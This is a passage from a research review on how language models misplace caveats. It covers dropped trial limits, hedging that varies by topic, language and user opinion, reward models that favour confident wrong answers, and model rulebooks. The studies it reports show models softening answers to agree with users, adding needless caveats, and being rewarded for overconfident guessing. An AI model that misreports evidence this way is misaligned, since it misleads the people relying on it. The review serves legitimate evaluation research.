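| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 of 38 | 5 of 38 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3 of 38 | 6 of 38 |
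| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 of 38 | 5 of 38 |

A short answer can't be expected to list every uncertainty, but the second column is more worrying because even a patient who asked about uncertainties directly would have missed about five in six. Most models also gave similar, vague uncertainties for every drug, which are no more informative than a routine disclaimer. Counting disclaimers, as in the research on their decline in medical answers, wouldn't reveal this problem.

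This was a short conference abstract, and all four models are now old. Later trials may have settled some of the uncertainties that the FDA recorded at approval, in which case omitting them would have been right.

### Why models both add and drop caveats

These results seem to contradict the two studies in which models added unfounded doubts. One explanation is that models tend to drop a source's specific limits when they retell it, but add general doubt when they check a text or advise someone. This is an interpretation, because none of these studies measured both errors in the same models and texts.

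A model could plausibly drop specific qualifications when summarizing a study and add generic ones when evaluating it, because the two tasks reward different things. A summary has to be short and readable, and a dose or a follow-up period looks like a minor detail. Evaluators are supposed to find problems, and they can say "this does not establish a general effect" about almost any study without knowing much about it.

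Three results fit this explanation. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, models added almost no unfounded doubts when they polished a paragraph but many more when they had to check its claims. Asking for accuracy made GPT-6 Astra add doubts when it revised a paragraph, but made most models generalise more when they summarised an abstract. The answers about cancer drugs contained both errors, because the models gave general advice about the evidence but left out its specific limits.

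But the studies also used different models. The strongest evidence that models add doubt comes from GPT-6 Astra, while much of the evidence that they drop qualifications comes from small or older models. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty more often than it raised it even when writing news, which is a form of retelling. GPT-6 Astra also added doubts when it wrote paragraphs from a list of results, with no mention of a reviewer. Recent GPT models may be more cautious in most kinds of writing, and if so, the task would matter less than the model.

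To test this directly, researchers would give several current models the same set of studies and ask each model to polish, summarise, report as news, check and advise on every study. Experts would first list each study's specific limits. The researchers would then count how many of those limits survive and, separately, how many unsupported doubts the models add. They need both counts because a rewrite that replaces "over 26 weeks" with "more research is needed" might sound about as certain as the original, and a judge that compares only certainty could rate the two as equal.

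Some of the tools for studying dropped qualifications already exist. The categories in *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (2026) distinguish unsupported doubts from needless repetition of a valid limit. The claim tracker in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* also labels claims that a rewrite strengthens, so researchers could compare how often polishing and checking strengthen claims in the same paragraphs.

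If the task is the main cause, every model should omit more of the listed limitations when writing summaries and news reports, and add more unsupported doubts when checking claims and giving advice. If GPT-6 Astra also adds such doubts to its news reports, while Claude models given the same studies do not, the difference is mainly due to the models.

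## Uneven hedging across topics and phrasings

A model that adds caveats to some answers and omits them from others might hedge the right amount on average, but it would still mislead people because they compare answers.

Suppose a cannabis-based medicine and an ordinary painkiller have worked equally well against nerve pain, in the same number of trials of the same size and quality, and assessors rate the evidence for both at 80 out of 100. A chatbot writes "The painkiller reduces nerve pain", but "The cannabis-based medicine may help some people, although responses vary and more research is needed." A reader of both sentences rates the evidence at 90 for the painkiller and 70 for the cannabis medicine.

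The distortions are +10 and −10, which average zero, so a test that reported only the average would find nothing wrong. But the reader sees a 20-point gap between two equally supported claims, and may well choose the painkiller because of it. If *W* is the warranted strength of both claims, then:

gap = (inferred₁ − *W*) − (inferred₂ − *W*) = inferred₁ − inferred₂

*W* cancels out. Anyone who knows that two claims are equally well supported can therefore detect uneven hedging without deciding how strong the evidence is.

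Uneven hedging is also harder for readers to correct for than uniform hedging. If a chatbot made every claim look 20 points weaker, regular users could learn to add the 20 points back, but no single correction works when the error changes from topic to topic. Caveats on some claims may also make claims without them seem more credible, as in the implied truth effect.

A model should hedge more on claims with weaker support, so a study that finds more hedging on one topic than another shows a fault only if the evidence was equally strong for both.

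### Sensitive topics

For *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) gave six models 160 prompts on ten topics, repeating each prompt ten times. In a typical prompt, the user said they believed abortion is "totally justified", asked whether it is, and told the model to answer yes or no with a short explanation. Half the prompts also asked for reasons that support or challenge the user's view. The researchers counted an answer as balanced if it was neither yes nor no.

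| Topic | Balanced answers when the user only stated a belief | Balanced answers when the user also asked for support or a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LGBT rights | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| French Revolution | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| World War II | 0.2% | 0% |
| Freedom of speech | 0% | 0.2% |
| Climate change, philosophy, maths, physics, biology | 0% | 0% |

Philosophy is a fairer comparison for abortion than physics is. Evidence can't settle whether abortion is justified or whether Averroes was the greatest philosopher in history, but it can settle the physics question, which was whether gravity makes objects fall. The models answered yes or no to the Averroes question every time. A topic's sensitivity therefore seems to matter in itself, though not much, since over 90% of the answers on abortion also took a side, as the prompt demanded. All the balanced answers came from Gemini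 3 Pro, GPT-5 Nano and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none from the three open models.

The prompts on LGBT rights that only stated a belief allow a nearly matched comparison, because the models answered the same two questions whichever belief the user held. When the user believed that LGBT people should have equal rights in all areas of life, all 221 answers gave a yes or no. When the user believed they should not, 23 of 240 answers were balanced, leaving the question open. Only the user's opinion had changed, so the models may have been softening a disagreement.

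### Severe outcomes and worried users

In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) asked four chatbots what words such as "rare" and "common" mean in descriptions of medical risk. They varied how severe the condition was and whether the question sounded anxious, and counted the answers that gave no number.

The odds that a chatbot gave no number were 3.25 times as high for severe conditions as for mild ones, and 4.63 times as high for anxious questions as for calm ones. The four chatbots, all now old models, also differed widely. GPT-4o gave no number in 93.5% of its answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 30.9%. Claude's rate was 42.8% for anxious questions and, if half of the questions were anxious, as the published intervals suggest, about 19% for calm ones.

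A patient's anxiety isn't evidence about the risk, so it shouldn't affect whether the answer includes a number. Severity is a harder case. European guidance defines a "rare" side effect as one that affects 0.01–0.1% of patients, regardless of severity, but people often use the same word for different probabilities when the outcome is worse. A model therefore has some reason to be less sure what a doctor meant by "possible" when the disease is serious.

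Leaving out a number can make a risk look larger. People take "rare" to mean about 10% on average, a hundred times the upper limit in the guidance. The chatbots' own numbers would have only partly corrected this, because they averaged 4.2% for the same word. When the researchers required a number every time, the number also changed with severity or anxious wording in 33 of the 40 chatbot-word combinations.

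In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) kept the evidence equal across topics by presenting the same range of simulated forecasts as predictions about floods, cancer, drug allergies, gambling, restaurants and hikes to see the northern lights. Each forecast was a set of 100 probabilities, simulating the output of a forecasting system. They asked nine models to describe each set, choosing from seven phrases for likelihood and seven for certainty. When the most likely value was 75%, for example, most of the probabilities lay between about 62% and 86% in the least certain version, and between 72% and 78% in the most certain.

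The context alone could affect how consistently and accurately a model chose its phrases. The effect was smaller when the prompt stated the most likely value and the degree of certainty, so the model didn't have to work them out.

This is the right design for finding uneven hedging, but the paper's calibration score can't show which topics get weaker wording, because it measures whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher values within one context. A model that always used phrases one step weaker for cancer than for restaurants could get a perfect score on both.

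### The way people ask

*Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a school student's first paper, posted on the forum LessWrong, is a small experiment on how the forcefulness of a user's phrasing affects hedging. Three small models each answered 100 questions in three versions, giving 900 answers. One version invited "any caveats or nuances", one added nothing, and one demanded "No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." GPT-4o-mini then scored the hedging in each answer from 0 (none) to 4 (excessive).

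| Questions | Caveats invited | Nothing added | Qualifiers forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective, such as who wrote *Hamlet* | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Subjective, such as whether remote work is better | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |

The questions, and therefore the evidence, were the same in each version. But the added sentences asked for caveats or ruled them out, so the results may reflect instruction-following more than any effect of a forceful tone. The student acknowledges that the versions differed in content as well as tone. Each model also answered each version only once. A human rater's scores matched GPT-4o-mini's for 67 of 100 answers and were within a point for 92.

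Some of the invited caveats were reasonable. All three models hedged heavily on the number of continents, which depends on the convention used. Other caveats added little, such as a reminder that the boiling point of water changes with air pressure, even though the question had specified sea level.

People who forbid qualifiers know why the answer has none, but anyone they forward it to does not. Only one of the 900 answers included a warning about a similar problem. In it, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that eating meat is unethical, then explained that it had removed the qualifiers on request and that leaving them out was misleading.

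Asking a model to challenge a fact can lead it to add a misleading caveat. In an example from Adas and colleagues, a user believed that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees. A model confirmed this for flat surfaces when asked to support the belief. When asked to challenge it, a model called the belief "not universally true" and described triangles on a sphere. Both answers are correct, but the second makes school geometry sound doubtful.

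Pushback during a conversation might also change how much a model hedges. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, is relevant but tests something slightly different: whether pushback changes a model's rating of how much another answer hedges. Nine models rated answers to political questions on a scale taken from Anthropic's test of even-handedness:

1. No hedging: the answer argues one position directly.
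2. Minimal: it adds one minor caveat.
3. Moderate: it has several caveats, but its position is still clear.
4. Substantial: the caveats significantly weaken the argument.
5. Extreme: there are so many caveats that the position is hard to find.

Without pushback, fewer than 1% of the ratings changed when the researchers repeated the request or made trivial changes to it. The researchers then challenged each rating for up to ten rounds. 31.6% of the ratings moved by two points or more when the researchers claimed that three reviewers disagreed, and 71.9% did when another model argued against the rating and adapted its arguments.

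The rated answers stayed the same, so none of these changes reflected new evidence. On the five-point scale, about 72% of the changes were towards less hedging. But when the models only had to say whether an answer was hedged, about 87% were towards "hedged".

These results are a reason to distrust a rating given after an argument, but they don't show that models hedge more when users push back. Cheon's test with increasingly sceptical messages comes closer to testing this, but its results were mixed.

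Retelling a story from a different point of view can change a model's conclusion. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge who was to blame in 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts, about as many as asking the same question again did. Changing the point of view changed 24.3%.

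Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten stories and agreed that all kept the central conflict. But the rewriting also removed the forum's jargon, so the point of view wasn't the only difference. The figures cover only changed verdicts, so they exclude any case in which a model kept its verdict but added a "perhaps".

### Languages

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested three models on the same 7,494 exam questions in five languages. The prompts contained ten sample answers, half confident and half unsure, so that the models would say how sure they were. Speakers of each language rated the strength of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty or doubt.

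GPT-4o used weak expressions such as "I think" in 59% of its Japanese answers but about 4% of its English ones. It used strong expressions in 42% of its English answers, 53% of its German ones and 80% of its Mandarin ones. Accuracy can't explain these differences, because GPT-4o used strong expressions most often in Mandarin, where it answered the fewest questions correctly (76%, compared with 77% in Japanese and 81% in English).

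The extra hedges in Japanese may still be appropriate, because Japanese speakers hedge more often in ordinary conversation. To see how readers treat these hedges, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages and showed them the openings of answers to hard trivia questions. People relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, so they seem to have discounted the hedges. A program that counted hedges would find a large difference between the two languages, but readers might see only a small difference in how certain the answers sound. Rewriting the Japanese answers to match the English ones could make them sound too certain.

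Rathi and colleagues conclude from 2024 models that Japanese speakers run a higher risk of relying on wrong answers, 11.7% for GPT-4o compared with 7.5% in English. They get these figures by multiplying how often people rely on confident answers by how often such answers are wrong. This leaves out how often the model sounds confident in each language, so it doesn't give the risk across all answers.

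Language can also affect which side an answer leans towards. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write texts for, against and neutral on 14 political topics in 16 languages, then measured where each model's neutral texts fell between its texts for and against. Changing the language moved the neutral texts by 0.284 units on average, while changing the model moved them by 0.085. Replacing one word in the request with a near-synonym, such as "about" with "regarding", moved them by 0.163, almost twice as much as changing the model.

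These figures measure leaning rather than hedging, but they suggest that two people could ask the same chatbot for a neutral article and get texts that favour different sides. The researchers used only one translation of each phrase, so the translator's word choice may explain some of the effect of language.

### Arguments for and against

Amayuelas and colleagues also had a model judge rate how hedged the texts were on a scale from 1 to 5. It rated texts against a position 0.43 points more hedged than texts for it, with a difference in the same direction in all 16 languages. Models also refused to argue against a position 2.86 times as often as they refused to argue for it, although three of the 11 models accounted for most of the refusals.

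"For" meant in favour of gender and environmental policies, but also of religious belief, national identity and defence operations, so this result does not show a bias towards the left or the right.

The researchers didn't match the strength of the evidence on the two sides either. A case against "medical services" or "democratic governance" is probably harder to support than a case for them, so a model that hedges the case against them more may be describing the evidence correctly. The wording of the requests could also have contributed to the difference. Requests for the positive side used words such as "defending" and "promoting", while those for the negative side included "questioning", which invites a more tentative text.

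A fairer test of even-handedness would use findings that assessors consider equally well established, half unwelcome to the left and half to the right. It would then check whether the model hedges one half more than the other.

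## How training rewards misplaced caveats

Developers rarely decide on each caveat a chatbot writes. Most of its wording habits come from training, and several parts of training can reward adding or omitting a caveat regardless of the evidence.

### Where wording enters

A chatbot usually goes through five stages:

1. Pretraining: the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing.
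2. Supervised fine-tuning: it learns to imitate example answers that follow the developer's guidelines.
3. Comparison: raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one.
4. Reward modelling: a second model learns to predict the raters' choices.
5. Reinforcement learning: the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

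The last three stages make up preference training.

The human writing used in the first stage of training already contains many hedges that have little to do with evidence. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people hedge more when they talk to someone of higher status, such as a manager or a teacher. A hedge also protects the speaker, because someone who said "I am sure" faces more scrutiny after a mistake. A model that imitates such writing may hedge in the same places, even though it doesn't have the same social reasons to.

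In the fourth stage, the reward model gives each answer a score, *R*. For every pair that a rater has compared, training tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(*R*(chosen) − *R*(rejected))

The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts *z*, the difference between the scores, into the probability that a rater would choose the first answer. Equal scores give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

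This formula has no term for evidence. The two answers usually differ in length, tone and correctness at once, and the rater records only which one they prefer. If raters often reject vague answers, and vague answers often contain "may", the reward model can reduce its loss by giving "may" a low score even where it is the right word. Raters also notice an answer's tone immediately, whereas checking how many trials support a claim could take an hour.

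Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the raters' choices, a method called direct preference optimisation. This can produce the same biases because it uses the same choices.

### Reward models that penalise doubt

Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions about capital cities, with replies in 30 common wordings, and averaged its scores.

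| Wording of the reply | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Plain, such as "It's Nouakchott" | 4.03 |
| Emphatic, such as "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" | 0.82 |
| Hedged, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" | −1.86 |

Plain replies score 5.89 points higher than hedged ones. Under the formula above, that corresponds to a 99.7% chance that a rater would choose the plain reply.

Real raters were much less one-sided. They mildly disliked hedges but did not favor emphatic wording. In four comparison datasets that OpenAssistant had used for training, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). When the two texts in a pair differed in wording, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

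Those percentages imply that a text with a hedge had about 11% lower odds of being chosen. The reward model's scores imply odds of about 360 to 1 against the hedged reply. Much of the difference may be due to length, since a hedge makes up much of a short reply about a capital city but is only one of many things a rater sees in a longer text. The scores may also be unreliable on such short replies. Still, a small bias among raters can evidently become a large one in the reward model used in their place.

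Zhou and colleagues also compared models from before and after preference training. The earlier versions of GPT-3 hedged more often than they used emphatic wording, and the version with preference training did the reverse. The Llama 2 models showed the same reversal, although that comparison also included supervised fine-tuning. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the finding is historical.

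The result is similar when an answer states its confidence as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took good and bad answers from a standard test of reward models and added a random confidence score to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). Given two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently scored the high-confidence one higher, even when the answer was bad. When the bad answer had the high score and the good answer the low one, the reward models chose the bad answer much more often than they did without the scores.

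Leng and colleagues call this a bias towards high confidence, but it doesn't contradict the finding that raters don't favour certainty. They compared high confidence with low confidence, and the OpenAssistant model also scored emphatic replies above hedged ones. A chatbot is rewarded for leaving out doubt, but neither study shows that it gains more by adding "I'm certain" to a plain answer, which readers already take as a confident one.

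### Two ways to change the reward

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. The first gives the reward model extra training with high and low confidence scores on each answer, so that it learns to favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The second leaves the reward model alone and corrects its scores during reinforcement learning:

*r* = *q* + 2 × (*q* − average *q*) × (*s* − 0.5)

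Here *q* is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, the average is a running average over recent answers, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for a good answer (*q* = 1.0) and a poor one (*q* = −0.2) when the average is 0.4.

| Answer | Reward with stated confidence of 0.9 | Reward with stated confidence of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.48 | 0.52 |
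| Poor | −0.68 | 0.28 |

Training now rewards confidence only when the answer is better than usual. Both remedies improved the calibration of two small models. On school maths problems, for instance, the first remedy cut Llama3-8B's calibration error by 6.44 points compared with standard training, and accuracy rose by 2.73 points.

This is good evidence that the reward affects how models state their confidence, because the researchers changed the reward and the trained models then stated their confidence differently. But the second remedy defines a good answer as one with a high reward, so if raters like answers that oversell a supplement, it will reward high confidence in those answers.

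The bias had not gone away by 2026. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, among them the old OpenAssistant one and the leader of a public ranking. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers and checked whether the rewards followed this order:

right and direct ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

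All five reward models scored wrong answers higher when they had no hedge. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average, and they often gave the confident wrong answer the higher reward.

Their remedy needs no retraining. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers averaged these lists for hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, *p*, that roughly stands for hedging. They then removed it from each new answer before the model calculated the reward:

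*h*(new) = *h* − α(*p* · *h*)*p*

Setting α = 1 removes everything along that direction. The penalty for hedging shrank in all five models, while their average accuracy on a broad test stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models still rewarded direct answers more than hedged ones where they had ranked the right answer first, but now rewarded hedged answers more where they had not.

The same technique worked less consistently on the labels "confidence: low", "medium" and "high". For one model, the correlation between the best-rewarded label and the correctness of the answer rose from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, the full-strength correction lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, though a weaker correction did no harm. The second model's response to confidence labels apparently contained useful information, which the correction removed along with the bias.

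All of this concerns questions with a known answer. A reward model that scored hedges correctly on exam questions could still score "reduces anxiety" higher than "reduced anxiety in one trial of 40 people", since both may be marked correct.

### Tests without a penalty for guessing

Developers also use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model, and most benchmarks count "I don't know" as a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that this teaches models to guess, and proposes a different way to score answers.

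Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is above zero only when *p* > *t*. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75, and 9 points at 0.9, so a model that is 80% sure does better to abstain at the 0.9 threshold. Without a penalty, the expected score is *p*, and even a guess with a 1% chance of being correct beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt such penalties and state the threshold in the instructions,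 because a separate test of honesty would do little while all the others still rewarded guessing.

The argument fits a result that Ulmer and colleagues cite. In March 2025 the *Columbia Journalism Review* tested whether chatbots could identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its responses, and never declined to answer.

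This argument explains missing abstentions better than missing or misplaced caveats, though. Benchmarks usually grade the answer and ignore the wording around it, so a guess with a disclaimer, such as "It may be Canberra, but please check", scores the same as "Canberra". Benchmark scores therefore give developers no reason to remove empty caveats or keep informative ones.

The threshold also applies awkwardly to questions about evidence. If one small trial has found that a supplement improves sleep, the chance that the supplement works might be 40%, but the sentence "One small trial found an improvement" is almost certainly true. If a test accepts only "yes", "no" or "I don't know", a careful model would tend to answer "I don't know", which tells the reader nothing about the trial.

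### Pressures to add caveats

The law is the most obvious pressure on chatbots to add caveats to well-supported claims. Reward models that penalise doubt and benchmarks that ignore it can't explain those caveats. One of the three goals of the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, is to protect the company from "legal and reputational harm" and so keep its licence to operate (OpenAI, 2025). For medical, legal and financial advice, the February 2025 version called for a disclaimer that the assistant is not a professional and that the user should consult one.

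Since January 2025, a California law, AB 3030, has required clinics and doctors' offices to put a disclaimer on clinical messages to patients written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. Patients can learn from the disclaimer whether a professional checked the message, but not how strong the evidence for the treatment is.

A company that weighs only its own costs tends to add disclaimers everywhere. Suppose, using invented figures, that a disclaimer costs the company 1 unit in irritated users and a lawsuit costs 1,000. If the disclaimer prevents a lawsuit in 0.5% of answers with weak evidence and 0.2% of those with strong evidence, it saves on average 5 units per weak answer and 2 per strong one. Both savings exceed the cost of 1 unit, so the company adds the disclaimer to every answer. The disclaimer's likelihood ratio is then 1, even though the company knows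 that weak claims are riskier.

Demands for political neutrality could have a similar effect. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be neutral and nonpartisan. The models must also be truthful about facts, which includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

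The order's literal text doesn't require a balancing clause on settled science, and its first principle even weighs against one. But it is hard to decide what counts as reliable and contradictory, because the CDC, a federal agency, has published a page that makes the MMR question look open. A vendor that wants to appear neutral may also find it easier to add "however" than to defend a judgment about the evidence, especially if its buyers use something like the even-handedness test, in which answers earn credit for including opposing views. It is unclear whether the order has changed how any model hedges.

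Users may be another source of pressure. Fein and colleagues took questions that their reward models could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then gave agreeing with the user the higher reward in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a single direction had worked for hedging, but it could not reduce these errors without also making the models less likely to reward agreement with users who were right.

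A parent who writes that the MMR vaccine seems risky might get a sympathetic caveat because even partial agreement earned more reward in training. This is a guess, but Cheon's three small models did not give falsely balanced answers when users sounded sceptical. Where developers use model judges instead of human raters, AI reviewers' preference for qualified text could also lead to more caveats, at least in research writing.

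### What the rulebooks ask for

Written guidelines affect training through the people who prepare the data. OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), the first draft of the Model Spec, describes itself as guidance for researchers and data labellers who produce preference-training data. OpenAI was also working on ways for models to learn from the document directly.

That draft ranked the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Fein and colleagues used the same order, without the option of not answering, and all five of their reward models violated it, so a developer can write down the right preference and still train on rewards that contradict it.

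The October 2025 version lists "expressing uncertainty" among the ways to limit the damage from mistakes such as a wrong medication dose. It also says to give different views attention in proportion to the evidence for them, and warns against "false neutrality or excessive qualifications". A model that followed these instructions would have no reason to add the *Lancet* clause to its answer about MMR.

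OpenAI has revised the document at least twice since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update in August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The second change matters for questions such as "Why do vaccines cause autism?", where a good answer has to start by rejecting the premise.

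A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026, when OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that five values now organise the rules. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A Taiwanese news article, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), reports that objectivity remains a strong default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one because it has guessed what the user would like. Under that rule, the model should not soften an answer just because the user sounds sceptical.

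Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the revision also drops most of the rules about style. This may leave more of the wording to whatever raters and reward models favour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version close to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Caveats often involve difficult cases. Nearly anyone can see that a statement that the earth is round needs no caveat, but it is much harder to decide how many words to give a plausible minority view on the best diet for diabetes.

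Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgment than on rules. Under it, Claude should be calibrated and should express a belief with no more or less confidence than it has. The constitution treats deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty, and lists needless caveats among the familiar failures of an overcautious model. On contested questions, Claude should be balanced, but it should avoid false balance and speak plainly where the evidence is clear.

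A model following either document would give the same answer about MMR. However, the Spec's rule about proportion concerns the support for each view, while the constitution's rule about calibration concerns the model's confidence. A calibrated model can still misreport the evidence, but the constitution's passage on contested questions addresses this problem.

So neither company asks for misplaced caveats, with the partial exception of disclaimers on professional advice. When models write them anyway, training has probably failed to teach the rules. One reason may be that the rules are hard to apply. To judge whether an answer gives each view the right weight, a labeller must know the evidence, and someone who labels hundreds of answers a week on every subject usually won't. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026)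 describes the tests OpenAI published in March 2026 to measure how well they do.

### Fewer caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant

A developer can also change the number of caveats deliberately. In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, a model for everyday conversations, and said it had cut down on unnecessary caveats, needless refusals and moralising introductions. OpenAI described these mainly as interruptions that annoyed users.

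Users' complaints about routine caveats are fair, but removing caveats doesn't necessarily make a chatbot's answers more informative. If a developer removed half of them at random, the likelihood ratio (how many times more often caveats appear on weak claims than on strong ones) would stay the same. Readers would gain only if the developer removed a larger share of the caveats from strong claims than from weak ones. User complaints are a poor guide to which caveats to remove, because an accurate warning can be as irritating as an empty one.

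GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both released after GPT-5.3 Instant, still added many unsupported qualifications when *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* tested them on research paragraphs. They were revising papers rather than chatting, so this result is compatible with the earlier change. Together, the two observations suggest that a developer can reduce caveats in one kind of writing while they increase in another.

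### Does training spare general disclaimers?

These pressures suggest the hypothesis that training penalises specific doubt about an answer but tolerates general disclaimers, so models learn to replace doubt with disclaimers. "I'm not sure this is right" lowers the reward, whereas "Consult a professional" barely lowers it, protects the company and doesn't make the answer look wrong.

This explanation fits the answers about cancer drugs that Cherla and colleagues examined, which expressed similar, vague uncertainties for every drug but left out most of the specific ones that the FDA had recorded. Two other results don't fit it. Sharma and colleagues found that statements such as "I am not a doctor" had almost disappeared from medical answers by 2025, which is hard to explain if training tolerates them, although they did not count advice to see a physician. Also, GPT-6 Astra's unsupported doubts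 about research papers were often quite specific, not vague.

Disclaimers also affect rewards by making answers longer. Fein and colleagues found that the old OpenAssistant reward model gave higher rewards to long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. Disclaimers may thus have slightly raised rewards under older models and slightly lowered them under newer ones, which would match the decline in disclaimers. But the long answers in that test averaged 477 words and the short ones 171, while a one-sentence disclaimer adds perhaps 15, so the finding may not apply to such a small difference in length.

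The reward studies can't decide the question, because they tested only doubt about the answer itself, in phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" or in a low confidence score. None of them scored a routine disclaimer or a balancing clause. The missing experiment would be cheap, since the reward models are public. Researchers could take a claim with weak support, such as the one about the sleep supplement, and add one sentence at a time:

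| Added sentence | What it tests |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure about this." | Doubt about the model's own answer |
| "The only trial had 40 participants." | A specific limit of the evidence |
| "Everyone is different, so consult a doctor." | A routine disclaimer |
| "Sleep is an important part of daily life." | The effect of length alone |

They would then repeat the test with a well-tested claim, replacing the second sentence with one about a minor limit of that claim's evidence. If the hypothesis is right, the first two sentences will lower the reward for both claims relative to the sentence about daily life, but the disclaimer will not. A reward model that tracked the evidence would instead score the weak claim higher when its specific limit was added, and would not score either claim higher for the disclaimer.

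Even a clear result would show only what the reward model favours. Fein and colleagues did not examine how far chatbots pick up these biases during training, and they note that the starting model and the training algorithm may also matter. Testing this would require training copies of one model with different rewards and counting the caveats each copy writes. Leng and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on stated confidence, but no study appears to have done so for routine disclaimers, balancing clauses or ungrounded qualifications, so nobody has traced a model's misplaced caveats to a particular step in its training.

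## How to measure the distortion

To find out which step in training causes misplaced caveats, researchers would need a way to score them. Counts of ungrounded qualifications, the reporting gap and pairwise comparisons of certainty all measure what a model wrote, not what readers concluded from it. Two other measures come closer: one compares an answer's wording with the model's own confidence, and the other compares readers' forecasts with the truth. But neither compares how strong readers think the evidence is with how strong it actually is.

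### Wording and the model's confidence

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, call an answer faithful if it sounds as sure as the model is. For an answer with *n* assertions, the score is

faithfulness = 1 − (1/*n*) × Σ |decisivenessᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Decisiveness is how probable an assertion would seem to someone who had read only the answer. The researchers used Gemini Ultra to estimate it. To measure confidence, they asked the model being tested the same question 20 more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the first. If one of the 20 does, the model's confidence is 95%. If the wording suggests only 60%, the gap is 0.35 and the faithfulness is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65.

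Yona and colleagues report an average that weights every level of confidence equally, so a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. None of the five models they tested, all now old, scored above 0.57 without an instruction to express uncertainty. The best score with such an instruction was 0.70.

A model can get a high score and still misreport the evidence, as long as it does so consistently. Suppose a chatbot writes "The evidence on MMR and autism is mixed" and repeats this in all 20 further answers. Its confidence is 100% and the sentence sounds decisive, so the answer is scored as almost perfectly faithful even though it is wrong about the evidence. The score also ignores direction, because a needless hedge and a missing hedge of the same size lower it equally.

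### Readers' forecasts and the truth

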